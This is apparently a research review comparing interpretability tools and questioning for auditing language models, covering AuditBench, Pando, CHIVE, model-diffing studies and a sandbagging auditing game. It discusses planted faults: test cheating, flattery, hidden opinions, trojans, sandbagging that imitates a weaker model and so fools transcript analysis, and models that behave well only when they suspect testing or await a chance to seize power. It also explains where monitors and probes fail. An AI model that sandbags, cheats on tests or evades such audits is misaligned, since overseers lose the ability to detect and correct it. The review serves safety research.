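Scaffolded text completion worked well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Agents succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the target had the milder training against confession and 82.6% when it had the harsher KTO training. This makes sense because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 is likely to produce similar text when asked to continue a document.

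Since the overall rate was 58.0%, the rate on models trained on transcripts must have been only about 31%. The top tool in the table ranks first almost entirely because of its results with one method of planting the behaviour. On models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

How much the white-box tools helped also depended on the model's training. On document-trained models with the milder training, the agent averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools and 40.2% with chat. On transcript-trained models with the same milder training, the tools made almost no difference, and on both types of KTO model the agent did between three and four points worse with them. In another Anthropic project, CHIVE, activation-reading tools did not help agents predict the effects of changes to a prompt.

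Part of this pattern may come from how the team tuned the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues chose settings such as the steering strength and the filters for autoencoder features by trying them on 12 of the models, all with the milder training. Settings chosen on KTO models might have worked better on those models.

The filters may also have removed useful evidence. Raw autoencoder output was too long and noisy for the agents, so a model removed features that looked generic. It was told to reject, among other things, features about the assistant's communication style. That is sensible for finding a hidden opinion about regulation, but several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and growing enthusiasm, are matters of style. A person with the patience to read the full list might have kept the feature that revealed the behaviour.

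Nobody knows which of the four training recipes produces targets most like a model that has become misaligned by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many kinds of target. In their results, changing the training recipe was enough to change the ranking of tools, even with the same agent, budget and planted behaviours. Replacing the agent with a person would probably sometimes change the ranking too.

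### The tool-to-agent gap

Several tools produced good evidence but did not help agents reach the correct answer more often. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, which they detected by comparing the agents' results with two static evaluations.

For one evaluation, the researchers put a tool's output into a single prompt and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that also powers the agent, for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. For the other, they told a stronger model what the behaviour was and asked whether each piece of output would help someone discover it. A tool passed on a given target if the stronger model judged at least a tenth of its outputs helpful. The researchers instructed the stronger model to reject clues that "a busy auditor scanning many outputs would likely miss or ignore". So even this static evaluation, in which no auditor takes part, depends on an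 assumption about how attentive an auditor is.

They suggest three explanations for the gap.

**Agents underuse good tools.** Scaffolded text completion reliably exposes certain behaviours in document-trained models. Agents given text completion without the scaffolding usually ignored it, and found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues add on the blog that agents often call a useful tool just five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat.

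This may be partly due to the agent's prompt, which instructs it to use tools strategically and not to "spend turns using a tool just because it exists." An agent that follows this instruction has little reason to keep trying a technique that did nothing the first few times. The comparison with the static evaluation is also slightly unfair. In that evaluation, the researchers chose the input and gave the target the word "Dear" 50 times, while the agent would have had to think of "Dear" unaided.

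A person who has chosen a tool, or has had an hour's training with it, would probably not forget that it exists. But they might give up on it early, because typing one document opening after another is tedious and most openings reveal nothing useful. So human auditors may also underuse the tool, though less than AI agents do, and a short list of openings that tend to work would help both.

**Noisy tools distract agents.** Agents almost always found the animal-welfare model's hidden behaviour with chat alone, but those that also had Petri's summaries missed it in 27 of 64 runs. The summaries describe how the target behaves in conversations that mostly tempt it to commit sabotage, so an agent that relies on them may never bring up animals.

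People could easily be distracted in this way too. Fifty summaries about sabotage would lead most readers to think sabotage is the issue. A person who knew how Petri chooses its scenarios could correct for this, but so could an agent if its instructions explained it. The problem also depends on which scenarios Petri uses. AuditBench used the first version, and Anthropic has since announced Petri 2.0 on its *Alignment Science Blog*, with 70 new scenarios.

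Agents can fail to follow up on useful evidence. Autoencoder features led agents to the hidden opinion about AI regulation in half the runs, but features about the input and output formats of programming problems did not lead them to the model that cheats on tests. The programming clue takes more work to follow up. Once an agent suspects that AI regulation matters, it only has to ask about regulation to get the model's opinion. The cheating model cheats only on problems that can't be solved, so an agent has to think of giving it one. Agents that asked ordinary programming questions were looking in the right area but saw no cheating.

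Whether a person would do better here probably depends on their experience. A programmer who has watched coding models cheat on tests might think of it immediately, while somebody without that experience would do no better than the agent. This is the hardest of the three problems to fix with a better display, because the output already contains the clue. It is also the one where two people could differ more from each other than people in general differ from agents.

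### Agents read for free

The text that tools return does not count towards an AuditBench agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. An agent can therefore ask for a hundred samples while using almost none of its limit. This suits the scaffolded tools, which return very long answers to short requests.

A person faces the opposite trade-off. A large batch contains 100 samples of up to 128 tokens each, or up to 12,800 tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, this is about 9,600 words, which would take 40 minutes to read at 240 words per minute. In the sabotage game run by Treutlein and colleagues, the human auditor had two hours to examine five models, and reading three such batches would have used all of that time.

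The three best tools in AuditBench are therefore among the most time-consuming for a person to use, and the benchmark was not designed to measure that time. The tools can still be useful to people. A person can skim the samples, and a repeated line about being an Anthropic researcher stands out. They could also ask for the small batch of 20, which takes about eight minutes, or have a model group similar samples together. But the uplift of 16 to 23 points doesn't account for reading time, so anyone who wants to know how much these tools help people would have to measure it again with that time included.

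### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Some agents can also examine the version of the target from before it acquired the fault. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models with the versions they were fine-tuned from. These included models trained to treat false facts as true, give dangerous advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret.

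They run both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fault. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract one model's activation from the other's, using the middle layer, and average over all the samples:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\,(h^{\text{finetuned}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j)$$

This average contains many clues about the fine-tuning, which shows that fine-tuning changed the model even outside relevant situations. The researchers translate the average into words with the logit lens and with a related method called Patchscope, which inserts the average into a prompt and records the words to which the model then assigns the highest probability. For the cat-loving model, these words include "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also add a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answers unrelated requests. When asked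 this way for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on reckless financial advice produced the line "Triple the risk to make returns?"

An agent running on GPT-5 receives these word lists along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 such requests. It forms hypotheses and tests them by sending a limited number of prompts to both models, and another model grades its final description. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat, and specific details over 30 times as well. The second ratio is less impressive than it sounds because, if it compares success rates, the chat-only agents got the details right at most about 3% of the time, and almost any real clue would produce a large ratio over such a low baseline.

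Still, this white-box tool helped agents a great deal, which one would not expect from AuditBench. Several differences could explain this. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent also starts with the tool's results and is told to base its first hypotheses on them, so it doesn't have to decide whether to use the tool. It is urged to use its whole allowance of prompts, while the AuditBench agent is told to use tools sparingly. Access to the earlier model is also valuable in itself, because comparing the two versions removes everything they have in common.

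Minder and colleagues used an agent partly because researchers who know the answer can read too much into a list of words. The lists themselves are easy to read. Anyone can look through twenty words that include "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" in a few seconds, without training in interpretability, so this tool is a good candidate for human auditors too. Its main drawback is that somebody must have kept the earlier version of the model.

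The targets in this experiment may be unrealistically easy. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, caused by fine-tuning examples that all share one theme. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared, although in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. They warn against treating such models as stand-ins for models with broader training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the same warning applies to AuditBench, because its models are also narrow fine-tunes. Tools that help a lot on these targets could help every kind of auditor less when the fault is more diffuse.

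*Diff Mining* later improved on this method. It compares the scores the two models give to possible next words, collects the words whose scores changed most, and groups them by theme if the model has learned several things at once. Agents given these lists did significantly better than agents given the output of earlier comparison methods. For models with many planted biases, the lists revealed more than a third of the biases.

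### Would a stronger agent need the same tools?

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, and 25,000 tokens is a small budget for an investigation. The 2025 agents ran for three to eight hours each, according to Boyer's notes. A stronger agent with more time might use plain text completion as persistently as the scaffolding does, which would shrink the 23-point difference.

Other weaknesses seem less likely to disappear by themselves. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the reward-model game, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model than Haiku 4.5. They also changed the agent's software and the grading rules, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those from 2025. Their agents still searched the wrong part of the training data first. When the search was restricted to the right part, it worked well by itself, and natural-language readouts of the target's activations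 added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the readouts in that case as "almost a distraction". Yet the same readouts raised the success rate of agents that had all of the data, and made it possible for agents with no data to win. Even for this one agent and this one target, a tool's value depended on what else the agent could use.

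## Do interpretability tools tell AI auditors anything that questioning would not?

An auditor can nearly always question its target, so an interpretability tool is worth having only if it adds to what the answers reveal. When AI auditors do better with such a tool, it may have supplied information that even good questions could not have brought out, or it may have made up for bad questions. An auditor who already asks good questions can expect to benefit only in the first case.

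### The elicitation confounder

In AuditBench, agents with an activation oracle usually exposed the model that argues against AI regulation, while agents with chat alone almost never did. Scaffolded prefilling, which doesn't examine the model's internals, worked just as well as the oracle. Questioning could therefore have brought out the information, but the agents with chat alone had failed to ask in the right way. An auditor who would have tried prefilling anyway has little use for the oracle on this target.

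*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. Elicitation means getting a model to reveal something by prompting it. If prompting can reveal the fault, an apparent gain from reading the model's internals may only mean that the agent prompted badly. The paper argues that games like AuditBench can't rule this out, because they don't limit the number of questions or control how well the target explains itself.

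### Hidden rules and ten answers

The Pando benchmark controls both things. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each copy is given ten labelled facts and follows its own decision tree, which uses one to four of them. One branch of an example tree leads to yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The other seven facts, such as the user's trust score, make no difference.

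A third of the models learned to give only decisions, a third learned to add the true reason, and the rest learned to add a confident but false one. For example, a model in the last group with the rule above might say yes and give as its reasons that the user is unauthorized, the request is complex and the trust score is low.

The agent sees a model's decisions on ten randomly chosen cases. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule to explain them, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 further cases. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct. Some agents receive one extra source of evidence about the same ten cases. With prefilling, the model completes a reply that begins with its decision and the word "because".

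Two of the white-box tools use gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input. If $\Delta$ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and $e_t$ is the list of numbers representing token $t$, the token's importance is $\|\partial\Delta/\partial e_t\|$. Summing the importance of the tokens in each fact gives ten scores per case. Relevance patching changes the rules for computing the gradient so that it tracks each token's influence more faithfully. Another tool, circuit tracing, follows influence through the model's internal features.

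| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

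If the model explains itself truthfully, asking it works better than using any white-box tool. If it gives no explanation or a false one, relevance patching does best, and the last three tools are little or no better than no tool. The 90% confidence interval around each figure is about two points either way, so the gain from plain gradients is not much larger than this uncertainty. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, because all the agents saw the same cases.

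Some of the gain may also reflect poor reasoning by the agent. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions and combines the rest by vote. It uses no language model and no internals, yet it scored 77.1% on models without explanations, close to the score of the agent with gradients. The program has an advantage because it correctly assumes that the rule is a decision tree, but GPT-5.1 evidently missed some of the information in the ten decisions.

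### More questions, less need for a tool

When the agent had answers for only three cases, relevance patching gave it an advantage of about 10 points on models that gave no explanation or a false one. The advantage narrowed as the number of cases rose towards 50. This is consistent with Greenblatt's argument that people can substitute effort for a tool.

Pando's agents couldn't choose their questions either. An auditor who chose all ten questions could start with one case and then change one fact at a time, which would test nine of the ten facts. This would miss facts that matter only in combination, but it would be far more informative than ten random cases. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real audits are not limited to random questions and suggest, as a next step, letting the agent choose its own.

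In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 32 models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for one group. GPT-6 Astra wrote code to query each model with invented patients, so it could choose its questions and ask them easily. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs without seeing inside any model.

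For two neural networks without planted flaws, Liu and Yang also let the agent read the weights. With this access, it wrote a formula that explained 95.1% of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. These networks have only 25 inputs, so an agent can test them thoroughly with queries. A language model accepts any text, so questioning is far more likely to miss a fault.

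### Reading the subject instead of the decision

The tools that failed in Pando returned information about the target model, but most of it was not relevant to the model's hidden rule. Zhong and colleagues analysed why the tools' importance scores varied across five facts about cars. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation. With the logit lens, this accounted for only about 2%, while which fact was being scored accounted for 47%. So the logit lens could show that the model was processing the car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision. An auditor already knows that the colour was mentioned, because it is in the question.

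Another AI agent, Claude Code, also spent about 25 hours trying to improve the auditing agent. It tried 78 variants, and the best one was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching. This makes it less likely that the other readouts contained much useful evidence that a better prompt would have helped the auditing agent use.

Whether a tool helps may still depend on the fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), agents looked for biases planted in clinical models and could request readouts from three white-box tools as well as the model's answers. All three tools helped them find racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery of age bias by 0.21.

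### What a perfect auditor could gain

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let $E$ be everything the auditor has without the tool: the questions and answers so far, any explanation the model has given, and a new case. $Y$ is the model's decision on the new case, and $W$ is the tool's output. A perfect auditor, who makes the best possible use of whatever evidence is available, predicts $Y$ with accuracy $A(E)$ without the tool and $A(E,W)$ with it. Then

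$$0 \le A(E,W) - A(E) \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid E)}{2}}$$

The term $I(Y;W \mid E)$, the conditional mutual information between the tool's output and the decision, measures how much the output reveals about the decision to someone who already has the answers, the explanation and the new case. The perfect auditor gains at most the square root of half this quantity. If the output contains only what the answers already imply, both this quantity and the gain are zero.

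In the proof, the evidence puts the probability of "yes" at $\eta$, so the best guess is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + |\eta - \frac{1}{2}|$. A tool can raise the probability of a right guess only by changing $\eta$, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much $\eta$ can change, on average, for a given amount of information.

The limit is loose except when a tool adds almost no information. A yes-or-no decision contains at most one bit, and a tool that supplied the whole bit would have a limit of 59 points, although accuracy can rise at most 50 points above a coin toss. Even 0.0064 bits would allow a gain of 4.7 points, the amount that relevance patching added on models without explanations. The theorem is most useful for tools whose output is entirely redundant.

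The theorem also doesn't limit what a real auditor can gain. Suppose a tool summarizes the ten answers by printing "logging was off in every case where the model said yes". A perfect auditor would already have noticed this and would gain nothing, but a real one who had missed it might do much better. A tool can also make a real auditor do worse, because useless output may mislead them. By the theorem, this can't happen to a perfect auditor, who ignores such output. A tool's measured uplift therefore depends on both the information it adds and the auditor's ability to use the evidence. When a person takes over from an AI auditor with the same questions and answers, only the added information stays the same.

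### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Pando's rules are artificial. For their CHIVE project, Karvonen and colleagues collected odd behaviour that arose naturally. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag surprising responses. An agent then edited the prompts to find what caused each flagged response.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a programming function with parameters named "max" and "min", and it got the function's output range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had apparently caused it.

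Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test. An agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour. An edit counts as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. Some agents can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. They can't change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment.

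The table gives the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

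No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools considerably worsened Gemini's performance. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by varying the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, repeating the test on a second target, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings, but they found no gain.

### Why the readouts did not help

The agents did pay attention to the tools. With natural-language autoencoders, Opus reversed its answer on 16% of the effective edits and 10% of the ineffective ones, usually to "no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

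Karvonen and colleagues explain that the readouts usually mention both the part of the prompt that the edit changes and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever contain a statement that one causes the other. They checked the autoencoder's texts for 479 effective edits and found an explicit causal statement for only three. Weaker clues were common, but almost everything in them was already apparent from the conversation. Adding the clues to Opus's own prediction improved its score by just 0.001. In terms of Pando's theorem, the clues supplied almost no conditional information.

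In one failure, a model had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site. The user hadn't named a channel, and the model chose "xqc". That is a famous streamer's name, but the model had copied it from the prompt, where it was the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's texts mentioned famous streamers, so the agent decided that changing the default wouldn't change the model's choice. Without the texts, the agent had noticed where the name came from and predicted correctly.

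These tools find planted faults more easily than natural ones. If a model with a secret word represents "tree" when nobody has mentioned trees, an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. In CHIVE, the prompt contains the cause of the fault and everything related to it, so no concept stands out. A tool that helps a lot in auditing games may therefore help much less with natural faults, whoever uses it.

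### When nobody can run the experiment

In a commentary posted with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Marks, who supervised CHIVE, called the test fair and said it had lowered his opinion of the tools. But he said it did not cover the cases where he had most hope for them. In CHIVE, anyone can find out what an edit does by making it and looking at the result. Marks expects interpretability to help when such behavioural tests are hard to run.

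One of his examples is a model that refrains from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested. Auditors would like to see whether it still refrains in a more realistic test, but it is very hard to fake a convincing opportunity to kill someone. His other example is a model that knowingly gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. The argument comes from an earlier post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, which describes two models that respond identically to every input anyone can devise, although one is only waiting for a chance to seize power. Auditors can't distinguish them by asking questions, so any reliable difference in their activations would be new information.

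This is a good reason not to generalize from CHIVE to every use of the tools, but it isn't evidence that they work in the hard cases. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses such tools in its reports on new models precisely where nobody can check the answer. For example, Anthropic may report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back, which is the kind of causal claim the tools failed to support in CHIVE. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive until the tools do better on questions with known answers.

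Another defence of the tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for auditors to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of some odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an auditor could get similar hypotheses without a white-box tool, and would need to test them either way.

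### Comparing models by reading their answers

Simple methods have also proved hard to beat when auditors want to know how two models differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both models' answers to 1,000 user prompts and compared two ways of finding patterns in them. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the software groups and summarizes them. In the other, the answers are fed to a separate model, and a sparse autoencoder is used to find which of that model's features are active more often for one set. Neither method uses the internals of the models being compared, so the study tests sparse autoencoders as a way to analyse text, not the value of access to a target's internals.

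On 500 new prompts, the two methods were about equally good at predicting which model would show a given difference. The language-model method described the differences in more general terms. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language-model method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The general description would probably be more useful to a person, but Kempf and colleagues had language models rate the results, so they didn't measure how useful they were to people.

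Both methods missed the planted fault in one model, which secretly assumed that its user was female. Its answers to ordinary prompts hardly ever revealed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have exposed it, and Cywiński and colleagues had found a feature about women in the activations of such a model. Prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might also have worked. The case fits Marks's argument only if an auditor wouldn't have thought to try such prompts.

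### A person who asks good questions

No human auditor took part in any of these experiments, so any conclusion about people is an inference. Judging by the results, a skilled questioner who can test the behaviour directly has little reason to expect much from activation oracles or autoencoders. They could edit the prompt and look at the answers, which takes less work than interpreting a readout and gives better evidence about causes.

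Relevance patching is more promising. It identified the facts that mattered even when the model gave false reasons, and its output is only ten numbers per case, which a person could read quickly. Its advantage was largest when the agent had few answers. People usually have time for far fewer questions than an agent does, but they may choose better ones, and Pando can't show which difference matters more. Relevance patching would be harder to use on an ordinary conversation, where nobody has divided the input into ten labelled facts.

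A person could also benefit from a readout that only repeats information already in the conversation. CHIVE's agents are strong models that read the whole conversation, but a person skimming long code might overlook the parameter names, and a readout that mentioned them would help. An AI summary of the conversation might help just as much, so a study with people should compare the tool with such a summary and with no tool.

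The little direct experience that people have reported is discouraging. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes struggling to get much out of the oracles on a range of safety tasks, and finding it very difficult to judge how well they worked. This was not a controlled comparison with questioning alone, so it doesn't show whether a skilled person would have done any worse without the oracles.

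## Which interpretability tools help people find a model's faults?

Researchers tested explanation tools on people for years before they could test them on AI agents. Most of these experiments used small models that classify pictures, short texts or rows of data, and people often gained little from the tools. Recent auditing games with teams of experts are closer to a real audit, but there have been only a few, and none compared the same people with and without a tool.

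### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants predicted the model's decisions, received explanations, and then predicted the same decisions again. In the counterfactual version of the test, they saw an input with its explanation and predicted the model's decision on an edited copy.

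Without explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum, added 11 points on incomes but only 1 on reviews. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case added 9.5 points on the counterfactual test, but nothing when people predicted decisions on new inputs. No other method produced a statistically significant gain, and neither did a combination of four methods. The margins of error were about ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. It also made twenty overlapping comparisons, enough that one is likely to look significant by chance.

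Some explanations failed because they covered only the original input. One method explained a model's positive verdict on a review with a single rule, that the review contained the word "bittersweet". An edited version of the review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and participants had to guess the model's verdict.

Participants could not look back at the 16 explained examples while they predicted decisions on new inputs, and some struggled to remember what they had learned. An agent could keep all the examples in its prompt. A tool that fails with people for this reason might work with agents, or with people who can keep the examples on screen.

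Other early results were also mixed, according to the survey in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021). Visual highlights did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures. In another experiment, people could predict a model's output from certain explanations alone, but Hase and Bansal warn that such a test can be trivial. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability, which reveals the output.

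An auditor who can predict a model's output still has to notice when that output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some saw this formula and others saw only the prices it predicted. Some versions of the model used six more features, and a control group had no model.

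People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but seeing the formula didn't help them catch the model's mistakes. The model badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. Another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known selling price. The control group estimated that price most accurately, and the people who saw the formula did worst.

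Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overwhelmed people, so they missed the odd number of bathrooms. In the last experiment, they showed half of the participants a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Those participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. The formula also did no harm in an experiment where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

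Greenblatt's objection assumes that people need less help with noticing than agents do. The participants needed a lot of help, and an accurate white-box readout made them worse at it. But they were laypeople pricing apartments, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. The researchers used the same formula to find the model's weakness. It added a large sum per bathroom, so they could predict which apartments it would misprice. The same readout can therefore help someone who is looking for faults and hinder someone who is trying to complete a task.

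### Finding faults that researchers planted

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some of their models to rely on a spurious signal, such as a tag or a pattern of stripes that appeared only in pictures of one class. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The researchers told only one of two groups that spurious signals might be present.

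Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most affect a decision. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely".

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
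|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, so the tools raised some doubt. But influence functions raised the same doubt about the sound model, so they did not help people tell the two models apart. People who had the warning but no explanation still rated the faulty model 4, so the warning alone did not help either.

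TCAV's success is of limited use to an auditor because someone has to choose a concept before the tool can test it. Adebayo and colleagues found that when the spurious concept was not tested, the results for other concepts did not reveal the fault. Marks argues that forming a hypothesis is most of the work in an audit, and TCAV helps only after that. Highlighting methods had a different weakness, because they often marked a planted hospital tag on an X-ray even when the model did not rely on the tag.

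Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested tools that don't require an auditor to guess the fault first. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a trigger that makes a model give a particular wrong answer. For example, this classifier labelled many pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Feature-synthesis tools construct images that push the model towards the wrong answer, in the hope that the images will resemble the trigger. An auditor can use these tools without any pictures that contain the trigger.

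The 1,000 participants were in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best tools, but none brought them above 50% on average. The group that saw images from all nine tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin over the best single tools. No tool helped with triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans.

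These success rates are probably higher than an auditor could expect, because the question listed the right answer. Someone who sees a blurry shape with prongs may pick "fork" from a list of eight without being able to think of it unaided. The researchers also point out that models learn trojans unusually strongly, so real bugs may be much harder to find.

Readouts from inside a model can help people less than readouts from its output. Images made from the model's output for the wrong answer were more useful to participants than images made from ten internal neurons linked to that answer. Casper and colleagues think the internal neurons added features that had little to do with the trigger and distracted people.

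### Auditing games with human teams

Teams of experts have done better in some auditing games. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams won the reward-model game, which AI auditors won 13% of the time alone and 42% when pooled. But four teams are too few to show that people are better at this. If each team had the same chance of winning, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The AI auditors' figures have a different problem, because the researchers also used this game while developing the auditors, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

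The game does not show how much each tool helps people either, because a team that wins with chat, data search and interpretability tools might have won without some of them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of which tools helped. A sandbagging model hides its ability by underperforming on tests. One team trained five language models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. A second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. They also had a small model they knew was benign, for comparison. The table shows the second team's probability that each model was sandbagging.

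| Model | What it was | After 160 hours | After 80 more, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on computer-security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the comparison model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that they were confident only Cedar should be deployed. The team's probabilities may overstate how sure they were, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model to win.

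Transcript analysis mostly misled the team. They read samples of transcripts themselves, used a summarizing tool called Docent, and had AI agents compare each model's answers with those of the comparison model. In an easier practice game, this approach had caught one of two sandbaggers because its mistakes looked deliberate. Cedar's mistakes didn't look deliberate because its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model. The analysis also raised suspicions about harmless models. One AI agent found it suspicious that Baobab had scored 49.9% on a science test, almost exactly half. The team suspected Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was the comparison model with added layers that did nothing, but the team expected it to be more capable and mistook its ordinary weakness for deceit.

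Prompting misled the team more, because most of their first predictions relied on it. They tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for any that raised a model's score more than they should. They correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging on security tasks after its score rose by 8 points. But benign models improved too, often with prompts that had nothing to do with the test, and Yew improved more than Cedar. The auditors never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one. Sampling the user's turn did not expose the sandbaggers either.

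The auditors' interpretability tool was a deception probe, a simple classifier that scores how closely a model's activations resemble those of a model told to make dishonest statements. The probe scored Cedar high across many tests, and no other model showed the same pattern. The auditors saw this but did not rely on it. They had reason to be wary, because the probe also reacted to double negatives and wrongly raised suspicion of Maple when they calibrated it on a small set of ordinary conversations. A larger set would have removed that false alarm. They had also tested the probe by telling Oak to sandbag, found that the scores didn't rise, and sensibly ignored the probe for that model.

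The rules may have added to their caution. To win, the team had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough, and a high probe score is harder to defend than a strange transcript, which can be quoted. An AuditBench agent only has to include the right answer among ten guesses, so it can act on a score it does not understand. A person who wants to stop a model's release has to convince other people, so they will need a tool that also shows why its score is high.

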